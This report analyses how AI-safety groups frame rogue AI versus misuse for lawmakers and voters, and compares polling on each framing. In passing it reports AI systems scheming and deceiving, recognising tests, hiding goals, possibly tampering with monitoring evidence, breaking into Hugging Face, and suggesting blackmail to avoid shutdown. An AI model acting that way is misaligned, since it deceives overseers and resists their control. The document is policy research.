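In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy that openly aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes that nothing less will stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. The document doesn't mention terrorists or weapons. Its main audience is policymakers, but MIRI also wants to reach voters because elected officials try to please them.

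MIRI rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic. Lawmakers build majorities by compromising, and MIRI fears that compromise would leave any law to protect humanity too weak to work. It thinks officials will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations by being blunt, but hoped to keep a reputation for honesty.

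MIRI was more flexible about what it asked for. In the same document, it made "a less dramatic request" that governments and companies build an off switch so they could halt development later if they chose to.

That September, MIRI responded to a call for comments from the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) on its draft guidance about misuse. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft, acknowledged its focus on malicious people and noted that accidents and misalignment would need guidance later. According to the web page of MIRI's *Technical Governance Team*, the main advice was to stress how uncertain capability evaluations are and to use less optimistic language.

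The agency had asked about misuse and MIRI answered that question, so someone who read only that summary might not guess that MIRI wanted to shut down frontier development. When the government asked for comments on a broader document about generative AI, MIRI suggested adding the risks from misaligned systems. The letter on misuse, MIRI (2024), also introduces MIRI as a group concerned with AI that may surpass human abilities. One of the letter's two contacts, Peter Barnett, later co-wrote the 2025 governance agenda.

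The texts from 2025 are closer to each other. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers, and Barnett and Scher wrote their agenda for American national security officials and researchers. Both present loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and the agenda has "extinction" in its title. Barnett and Scher add dangers that security officials already deal with, such as terrorism and war, and give sceptics a separate reason to want an off switch. The book is simpler, as MIRI planned in its 2024 strategy, which proposed a short book for the public and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

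### The Future of Life Institute: jobs, children and weapons

In October 2025 the institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people eventually signed.

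The statement gives no reason for the ban, but the institute's press release does. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later-dated version of that release, lists economic displacement first, followed by lost freedoms, weaker human control, national security risks and finally human extinction. Misuse appears mainly in a comment from Bengio, who wants AI that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use".

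In its advice to the Trump administration that year, the institute had raised rogue AI more directly, asking for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. The public release included a similar request but began with people's livelihoods.

The difference was greater in 2026. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute might spend up to $8 million on a campaign called Protect What's Human, starting in five states. The announcement is about lost jobs, human dignity and chatbots that influence children, and does not mention extinction or weapons. It quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The National (2026) reports that the narrator of one advertisement wonders whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first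 dates "that shaped us". The campaign asks for "common-sense safety standards" without specifying any.

Five months later, the Future of Life Institute told lawmakers that frontier AI could help someone develop a biological weapon, cause mass casualties or cripple critical infrastructure. The model law it was promoting addresses catastrophic harm and would not directly protect anyone's job.

However, the institute also aimed the advertisements at state legislators, so it doesn't simply use one message for voters and another for lawmakers. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reports that it was spending $1.2 million in North Carolina to convince legislators they were running out of time to regulate AI. In Florida, it agreed to help state agencies train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. In Washington, the Future of Life Institute accused the White House of breaking a promise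 not to obstruct state child-safety laws.

*Turning Vision into Action* (2024), an earlier Future of Life Institute paper for the Senate, had a different emphasis. Its first policy chapter is about testing AGI and other advanced systems. Later chapters cover liability, chips, autonomous weapons and deepfakes, but none is devoted to jobs or children.

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders arranged for the institute's president, Max Tegmark, to brief senators in private, along with Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted them to discuss the break-in and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". The institute had talked to television viewers about hard work and first dates instead, but Tegmark has argued for caution in public for years,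 so his opinion was no secret.

### The Center for AI Safety and ControlAI

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction gives no cause and asks for no particular law. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with two co-authors in 2025, explains in much more detail how governments could keep terrorists from getting AI and deter rival states from racing. The public therefore heard about extinction, while governments heard about weapons and rivals. The Future of Life Institute did the opposite in 2026.

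This is the weakest comparison, because two years separate the texts and Hendrycks's co-authors came from outside the organisation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also covers loss of control. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", from the same year as the declaration, lists rogue AI as only one of four categories of risk, so the declaration's vagueness about causes matched what the organisation believed. The Center for AI Safety also publishes a newsletter for non-technical readers, and one issue covers automated warfare and technology jobs.

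ControlAI, a British non-profit, warns the public directly about extinction from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes its work with popular video makers, which has produced titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". ControlAI's own videos drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Other videos that AI safety groups support don't discuss the worst forecasts. Some explain how researchers measure AI progress, and others show existing systems behaving unexpectedly.

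The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Organisation | What the public text stresses and requests | What the text for policymakers stresses and requests |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Extinction by misaligned AI, with no mention of misuse; a worldwide shutdown | Misuse, with misalignment left for later; more caution about test results |
| MIRI, 2025 | Extinction by superhuman AI; a worldwide halt | Loss of control first, then misuse, war and lock-in; an off switch that could lead to a halt |
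| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Economic displacement first and extinction last; a ban on superintelligence | AI that escapes control; a moratorium and off switches |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Jobs and children, with no mention of extinction or weapons; unspecified safety standards | Biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure; strict liability |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 and 2025 | Extinction, with no cause given; making the risk a global priority | Terrorists, rival states and loss of control; chip tracking, secure weights and deterrence |

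### What lawmakers had heard by September 2026

In 2024 a reader of MIRI's communications strategy complained that many American policymakers had heard they should fear AI because of biological weapons, but no clear argument about autonomous systems, misalignment or an AI takeover. This was one person's impression, but events in 2023 fit it. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that rogue AI was one of four main subjects at the international AI summit Britain held that November, but that delegates regarded existing systems as "relatively easily controlled" and no threat to human existence. Days earlier, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that was vague on many subjects but specific about biology. It set a lower computing-power threshold for companies to report models trained mainly on biological data than for any other models.

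The complaint was becoming outdated before September 2026. A 2025 Senate bill named loss of control and scheming, and by July 2026 Rep. Ted Lieu's office had shared coverage that included a warning that powerful AI systems can "go rogue".

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. According to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Reuters, 2026), the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff, and included lawmakers who seldom play a major part in AI debates.

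Anthropic's chief executive had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% before Coxon gave his warning. Many members of Congress had apparently missed or discounted such statements, but they took notice when Coxon, an employee, gave up his shares to repeat the warning two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

Three weeks later, a Senate subcommittee heard a detailed case that misalignment is a danger. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that models already scheme, meaning that they knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) quotes him calling recent incidents "our warning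 shots".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the small non-profit AI Futures Project, gave the argument step by step in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He began with the companies' plan to automate AI research, which he thinks has about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. Companies would then run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on the agents' own explanations to know what was going on. Today's systems already pursue goals nobody gave them, and sometimes hide that they are doing so.

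Kokotajlo warned that people may stop noticing misalignment, because models increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, and their hacking skills may let them tamper with the evidence. He feared that companies would believe they had fixed the problem when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". He asked the government to make companies more open about such incidents. He also wanted companies to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from about half to perhaps 10%.

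This was the argument the reader in 2024 had found missing. Kokotajlo's five-minute statement did not mention biological weapons or extinction, although he was a frank witness and the possibility of extinction had alarmed Congress three weeks earlier.

The senators also heard about misuse. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controlled the utility's equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

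Several senators raised concerns at the hearing that they already had. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China, and Ashley Moody raised fraud and harm to children. Ruben Gallego engaged more directly with the warning about oversight, asking when AI systems would communicate in ways that people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," meaning that this had already begun a year earlier.

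The warning was also reaching local politicians. In October, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that former AI company staff had testified to the New York City Council about losing control of AI. The 2024 complaint therefore no longer fairly describes American lawmakers in general, although those who have heard the argument may not have accepted it.

### Why the messages differ

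An agency can act only within its remit. The US AI Safety Institute had asked how to manage misuse, and a long essay on extinction would not have helped it finish its guidance on that subject. Security agencies are used to thinking about hostile people, and the title of the Senate hearing reflects this by describing rogue AI as a source of attacks. A misaligned model is harder to fit into their work before it has attacked anyone.

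The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". Anyone who needed that lawmaker's vote would have good reason to begin with a less extreme threat, such as a hacked water utility.

Biological weapons were a convenient subject for the 2023 summit because every country there belonged to the treaty that bans them, and CSIS expected consensus on related safety measures to be reasonably easy. Cyberattacks were more awkward. Many American officials worried about hacking by the Chinese government, but Britain had invited China, so for diplomatic reasons the delegates talked about criminals and other groups outside government instead.

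Campaigners also need allies. Ben Cumming, who runs communications at the Future of Life Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". He was describing a declaration that labour unions and a conservative think tank had joined. Some of these allies do not share the fear of extinction, and might leave a campaign that required them to. The public may be no easier to persuade, since research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that people rank existential risk last among their worries about AI.

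MIRI's governance team also advises people that a large coalition is likely to be more useful than a small, passionate one, and tells them to be candid about catastrophic risk. Building a large coalition while being candid is harder than doing either alone, because each new ally may have a different reason for joining.

### Selection and concealment

The most serious accusation is in MIRI's communications strategy, which claims that many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but give the public a "watered-down version". If so, they are hiding how worried they are. But MIRI names no one and gives no examples, and it made the claim while arguing that its own approach was better.

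Defenders of tailored messages reply that all campaigners choose what to emphasise. A doctor who wants to ban smoking in restaurants might talk to waiters about their lungs and to the finance ministry about hospital bills. Both arguments are true, and she would happily make either one to both audiences. Defenders can argue that AI campaigners are also being truthful when they choose whether to talk about criminals misusing models, chatbots harming children, or OpenAI losing control of its agents, since all three have happened.

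The doctor is selecting her arguments. She would be concealing something if she denied her real aim, or arranged matters so that her audience could not discover it. By that standard, none of the texts compared here is a clear case of concealment:

- MIRI told a government agency about misuse after publishing its wish for a worldwide shutdown.
- Barnett and Scher tell sceptics that an off switch would help against terrorism, but they also state that their own reason is loss of control.
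- The Future of Life Institute left extinction out of its advertisements, but Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* page warns of "increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI systems". Another of its web pages lists the campaign beside a study of why superintelligent agents would absorb power.

Publishing the full argument somewhere is a low standard, though, because few people who see an advertisement will look up its sponsor's research. A viewer in Iowa could reasonably conclude that the institute is a child-safety group. If that viewer later learned that the institute wants to ban superintelligence, they might feel tricked, even though every sentence in the advertisement was true.

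Broad phrases can mislead people in a similar way. A parent and an organisation would both sign a petition to keep AI "under human control", though the parent may think it means stopping a chatbot from manipulating a teenager, while the organisation means preventing an AI takeover. People in AI safety had a similar argument years ago, when one writer proposed calling everything from a clumsy household robot to a runaway superintelligence an "AI accident", hoping that sceptics and worriers would see how much they agreed on. A critic answered that the worriers would get "fewer funny looks" only by muddling the issues.

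Choosing which details to emphasise can also distort how serious a danger seems. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it drew 10 million views. The murder detail came from Anthropic's paper, but a title that focuses on the most lurid part of an experiment gives viewers a poor idea of what the researchers were studying.

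Readers can judge a tailored message by asking what the speaker would do if the problem it describes were solved. The doctor could stop campaigning if restaurants found another way to protect waiters' lungs and cut hospital bills, because those were her reasons. If laws protected children from chatbots, the Future of Life Institute would still want to ban superintelligence. In its advertisements, the institute is honest about one of its concerns but doesn't explain what would satisfy the organisation.

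### Does the wrong reason lead to the wrong rule?

The smoking example favours the defenders, because the doctor wants the same ban whether she talks about lungs or money. With AI, the reason people hear can affect which rule they choose. Someone worried about biological weapons will want tests of whether a model helps make them, and strict limits on who can use it. Someone worried about children will want age checks and restrictions on companion chatbots. Neither needs to care what a company's agents do on its own servers before release, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

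An invented example shows how a tailored argument can fail. Suppose an organisation wants companies to test models before using them internally. It expects this to cut the risk of a rogue AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the risk of catastrophic misuse by 0.1 points, but it tells a senator only about misuse. A company then suggests a cheaper rule that would make firms that produce DNA to order check their customers. This would cut the misuse risk by 0.3 points and do nothing about rogue AI. Based on what she has heard, the senator should choose the company's rule, because 0.3 is more than 0.1. If the organisation had also told her about the larger benefit, the reduction in rogue AI risk, she would have compared 0.3 with 1.1 and had reason to choose testing.

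Conversely, a campaign that talks only about extinction might win a ban on superintelligence but leave hospitals exposed to criminals who use open-weight models.

Some defenders answer that voters and legislators need different things. In their view, voters create the pressure for a law but are not very sensitive to fine differences between messages, which matter when someone drafts the law. These defenders also connect today's harms to a future takeover, because both can come from failing to make AI systems do what people want. If parents, artists and people who fear extinction together won a rule barring companies from releasing frontier models until they met a long list of safety conditions, the rule would slow dangerous development whatever its supporters' motives.

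That is plausible for a broad licensing law, as long as the people who fear rogue AI are still involved when legislators write the details. It is much less convincing for narrow rules. A coalition that formed around children might stop campaigning once it wins a good law on chatbots, and the organisation would have spent its money on a problem it considers secondary.

Critics also warn that people will stop trusting organisations whose messages vary. There is already plenty of distrust, but much of it has other causes. At the 2023 summit, many civil rights and labour groups suspected that powerful companies had taken over AI safety, because the organisers openly focused on the most advanced models. Political groups backed by technology companies call AI safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. A consistent message about extinction would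 not satisfy either set of critics.

Organisations that speak frankly can face worse accusations. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lehane's response shows how opponents can use a blunt message against campaigners. The posts don't show that the book caused the attack, however, and OpenAI is one of the companies the campaigners want to restrain.

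The reaction to Coxon is the best evidence for MIRI's view that plain warnings can move politicians. But the warning's effect is hard to separate from its timing, since the break-in had already put rogue AI in the news, and the effect on legislation was limited. Republican leaders in the House had given Solender no sign that they considered the matter urgent. At the hearing, senators heard that people might lose control of AI without noticing until it was too late, and Hawley's main answer was "if you break it, you pay for it." That rule would help after another break-in like July's, but not after the kind of disaster MIRI fears.

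## How do audiences respond to each account?

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, though most worry about both. In a test of 18 campaign messages, warnings about jobs and children did best and warnings about existential risk did worst. That result fits the Future of Life Institute's decision to leave extinction out of its advertisements. Yet in polls, more than four in five voters say they want Congress to deal with the risk of losing control of AI.

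### Which danger worries people more?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 12% gave no opinion. Misuse was the more common concern even though the poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue agents, which probably increased concern about rogue AI.

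"Humans using AI to do harm" is a broad category, though. It covers a terrorist's virus, a dictator's surveillance cameras and a faked video, so many of the 52% may not have had a catastrophe in mind. People who chose misuse had not necessarily dismissed the danger from AI agents. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 73 and 52 add up to 125, at least 25% of respondents must have had this concern while worrying more about human misuse than about AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

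Misuse also came first when people rated separate worries. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study by the website Clearer Thinking, which recruited 403 people through its own survey platform in October 2025. Participants read about 16 possible problems and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and all three mainly involve people using AI against other people. Concentration of power ranked fifth, gradually ceding control to AI systems seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth.

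The ranking below third place means little, because most of those scores were too close to distinguish statistically. On average, participants were at least "somewhat concerned" about everything on the list except the suffering of AI systems. The description of superintelligence also mixed the two accounts. Participants had to imagine one person using such a system to control the world, and then a system that nobody could control. Biological weapons were not on the list, so the study shows only that familiar kinds of misuse worry people more than rogue AI does.

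People may not separate the two dangers when they talk freely. In April 2026 the polling company YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold 1,184 conversations about what Americans would like to tell the heads of AI companies. One in five people raised "long term existential risk", a theme that included both AI escaping human control and people turning it into a weapon. AI-assisted crime, violence and self-harm formed another theme. The participants volunteered to talk to an AI interviewer, so they do not represent the whole public.

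### Which messages would make people act?

Campaigners need to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, which is a different question from what worries them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked this directly. It covered 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using online panels with demographic quotas. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors come from the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

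The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Suppose that one question, invented here, offered these four:

- AI could take your job.
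- A chatbot could harm your child.
- Terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon.
- AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity.

If a respondent picks the chatbot message as the most compelling of four and the extinction message as the least, researchers can infer five of the six possible comparisons. The chatbot ranks above the other three, and jobs and weapons both rank above extinction, so only the order of jobs and weapons is unknown. After thousands of such answers, researchers can score each message by how often people pick it as most and least compelling. A score of about zero means people pick it equally often as each.

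This method stops people from calling every message important. But one message has to rank last, so a low score doesn't mean that people disagree with it. The respondent in the example may believe that AI could wipe out humanity and still find the chatbot message a better reason to sign a petition.

The jobs theme scored highest, followed by children. Messages about children also performed the most consistently. Weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest, mainly from people who had voted for Donald Trump and from the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

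If the messages appeared at random, about four of each person's 15 questions would have included both a weapons message and an existential-risk message, so the test compared the two themes often. Weapons did better, which is a hint that misuse makes the stronger message. But the themes differ in more than who causes the harm. A bomb or a virus is easier to picture than extinction, which is abstract and need not involve a rogue AI.

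Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The third would also explain why messages about jobs and children did better than messages about weapons, but the first should weaken any message about mass death.

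Internet searches give some evidence of what people look up without a pollster's prompting. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread about a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that searches are a poor guide to lasting political interest, but the pattern here matches the message test's results.

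Even the winning theme may not produce much action. In the foundation's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey measured which message people found most compelling, but nobody checked whether they later signed or wrote anything.

### Can a real incident change minds?

The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Research from the summer of 2026 suggests that the break-in made rogue AI more believable. Engagious ran separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script about AI risk.

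In July the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script described the break-in instead. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both groups.

Distrust helps explain the company leaders' failure. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A listener who distrusts Altman may hear a warning from him as an advertisement, but doesn't need to trust him to be persuaded by an actual break-in.

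However, Engagious changed several things at once. In the August script, it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with a claim that AI is dehumanising. The incident probably explains much of the difference, but it is impossible to tell from the groups how much. Engagious's summary does not give the groups' size or name a sponsor.

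The script also combined the two accounts. After the break-in, it described people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to control others, and AI threatening humanity on its own. The break-in is a story about misbehaving machines, but by showing what agents can do, it may also have made misuse more believable.

A long argument can also change minds, at least among people who come to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk by MIRI's president, Nate Soares, at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections for about 50. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

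Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The study had no control group, Soares co-wrote it, and some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. There was no matching talk about terrorists, so the event cannot show which account is more persuasive, but it does show that people can respond to an extinction message when they spend an hour on the subject, even though the message does badly in a single sentence.

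Conservatives may remain harder to persuade. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If that trend continues, extinction risk from AI could become a partisan issue.

### How much support do rules get?

Support for rules is much less partisan. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In the survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it, while 7% disagreed. Agreement was 87% among Democrats and 82% among Republicans. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems had 86% support.

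The institute also asked voters to choose between policies. One would require companies to take safety and security measures, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Voters preferred this policy to having no regulation and holding users responsible for anything illegal, by 78% to 8%. They also preferred it to a ban on more powerful AI, by 66% to 21%.

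The 78% figure favors supporters of joint rules, because anyone who feared either danger had a reason to choose that option. For the same reason, it can't show which danger mattered to them. The alternative, punishing users, was also weak against rogue AI because it does nothing about a system that acts without being told to.

A separate survey question described government tests of whether models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses", all of which are forms of misuse (AI Policy Institute, 2026). Overall, 59% of respondents supported such tests, with support at 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The survey included about 339 Republicans, and if it included about as many Democrats, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly ten points, so the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

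Other results make it more likely that the partisan difference is real. Republicans in the same survey were also more likely than Democrats to support controlling AI exports to adversaries (72% to 61%). In the focus groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips, and Trump voters were among those most interested in messages about weapons of mass destruction. Campaigns about misuse probably appeal to conservatives most when they describe it as a threat to national security.

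Participants in the July focus groups supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports, a kill switch and stronger export controls. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were more willing to accept specific measures. Some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently. A campaign may therefore win support for a kill switch without convincing people that AI could end humanity.

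The public also wants companies to slow down. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, even if they delayed development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten people in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC wanted AI kept under human control, though they may have understood that broad phrase in different ways.

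### Agreeing, ranking and acting

Most voters want Congress to address loss of control, but existential risk is the worst theme for a campaign. These results seem to conflict, though the studies gave people different tasks, as the table shows.

| What people had to do | Result for misuse | Result for rogue AI or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the greater worry (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 52% | 33% |
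| Rate 16 worries (Travis M.) | Scams second, authoritarian control third | Ceding control seventh, superintelligence thirteenth |
| Pick messages that would make them act (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Weapons of mass destruction third of six themes | Existential risk last of six themes |
| Agree with a statement or support a proposal (AI Policy Institute) | 59% for national-security testing | 84% for action by Congress on loss of control |

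A hypothetical voter could give every answer that favours misuse in the first three rows and still agree with both policies in the last. She thinks Congress should keep AI under control because she sees no reason not to. She worries more about scams because someone recently called her using a copy of her son's voice. The only petition she would sign is about jobs, because her employer has started replacing staff with AI. Her opinions are consistent, but a campaigner who knew only one of them would misjudge her.

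Agreeing that AI could cause a catastrophe requires nothing of people, which helps explain why so many agree. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and included it. Most of the people who prioritized AI must therefore have had other reasons.

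Voters who give AI low priority may still care about it. A voter with a sick child and a rising rent may believe that AI is dangerous but put health care and prices first. She may also think that nothing she does will make any difference.

Older research found that people who rejected warnings about extinction from AI often also objected to how highly the risk was ranked. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up in which a new group explained their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 9% argued that AI would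 stay under human control.

One person doubted the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not take dictation reliably. Another was more afraid of governments using AI on their own people than of a rogue system. The first objection is weaker now that AI agents have broken into another company, but no number of such incidents would weaken the second.

Ratings and rankings can differ even within one organisation's research. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found similar concern about jobs (57%) and relationships (60%). Jobs did far better than existential risk only when Americans had to choose between messages. The forced choice probably exaggerates the difference in worry, but it is a better guide to which message a campaign should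 use.

### Sponsors, samples and wording

Several sponsors had an interest in the results. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and its findings support the kind of campaign it recommends. But many people in AI safety would prefer different findings, which makes these somewhat more credible. The title of the AI Policy Institute's report, "The AI Safety Majority", suggests advocacy, but the institute published the full wording of its questions. MIRI's president helped measure the effect of his own talk. Quinnipiac has no obvious stake in whether people fear rogue AI or human misuse.

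The Seismic Foundation and the AI Policy Institute both used online panels, which people join to take surveys. Weighting can correct for having too few older people or Trump voters, but not for every way that people who join panels differ from those who don't. For its July survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random telephone numbers. This avoids relying on people who signed up, though many people still refuse to answer. Misuse outranks rogue AI in studies with quite different methods, so the use of panels alone is unlikely to explain that result.

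The share of people who tell pollsters they fear AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In September, 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. In March, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and in early summer only 27% told Jain's pollsters that extinction by AI was likely. The surveys differed in date and method, but the share fell as the claim got stronger.

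Even "concerned" is ambiguous, because it can reflect how bad an outcome would be or how likely it is. A father may be very concerned that a car will hit his daughter, even though he thinks it very unlikely, while another parent may say she isn't concerned because the chance is small. The survey *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) avoided this problem by measuring perceived likelihood and impact separately among 400 American voters and 120 experts. It covered 18 scenarios and distinguished misuse, accidents and existential risk.

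The AI Policy Institute's 84% also came from a statement that made two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. A voter who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to watch it could not answer accurately. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Finally, the question about loss of control concerned a goal that is hard to oppose, while the question about national-security testing, which got 59%, concerned a particular government programme. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that rogue AI worries voters more.

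### Has anyone tested the two accounts against each other?

To isolate how the cause of the harm affects audiences' responses, researchers would need to give similar groups messages that differ only in that cause. For example, one group could read about a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help, and the other about the same pandemic started by a rogue AI. No published experiment on the public appears to have done this.

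*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI. According to the review, the stories raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. This should reassure campaigners who worry that talk of extinction will distract people from scams or discrimination. It does not show whether a story about terrorists using AI would have worked better.

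*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people judged hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. The results can show which features make a rule popular, but not whether fear of rogue AI or fear of misuse leads to more support, because the experiment did not vary the danger the rules were meant to prevent.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes the closest design, a survey of AI experts instead of the public. It randomly gave each expert one of four readings. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another, which served as the baseline, was a *Wired* news article about blocking malicious use of AI. A difference between those two groups could come from the type of danger, but it could also come from Russell's standing as a famous authority. His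 text is also a warning, whereas the *Wired* article is about a possible solution and may have reassured its readers.
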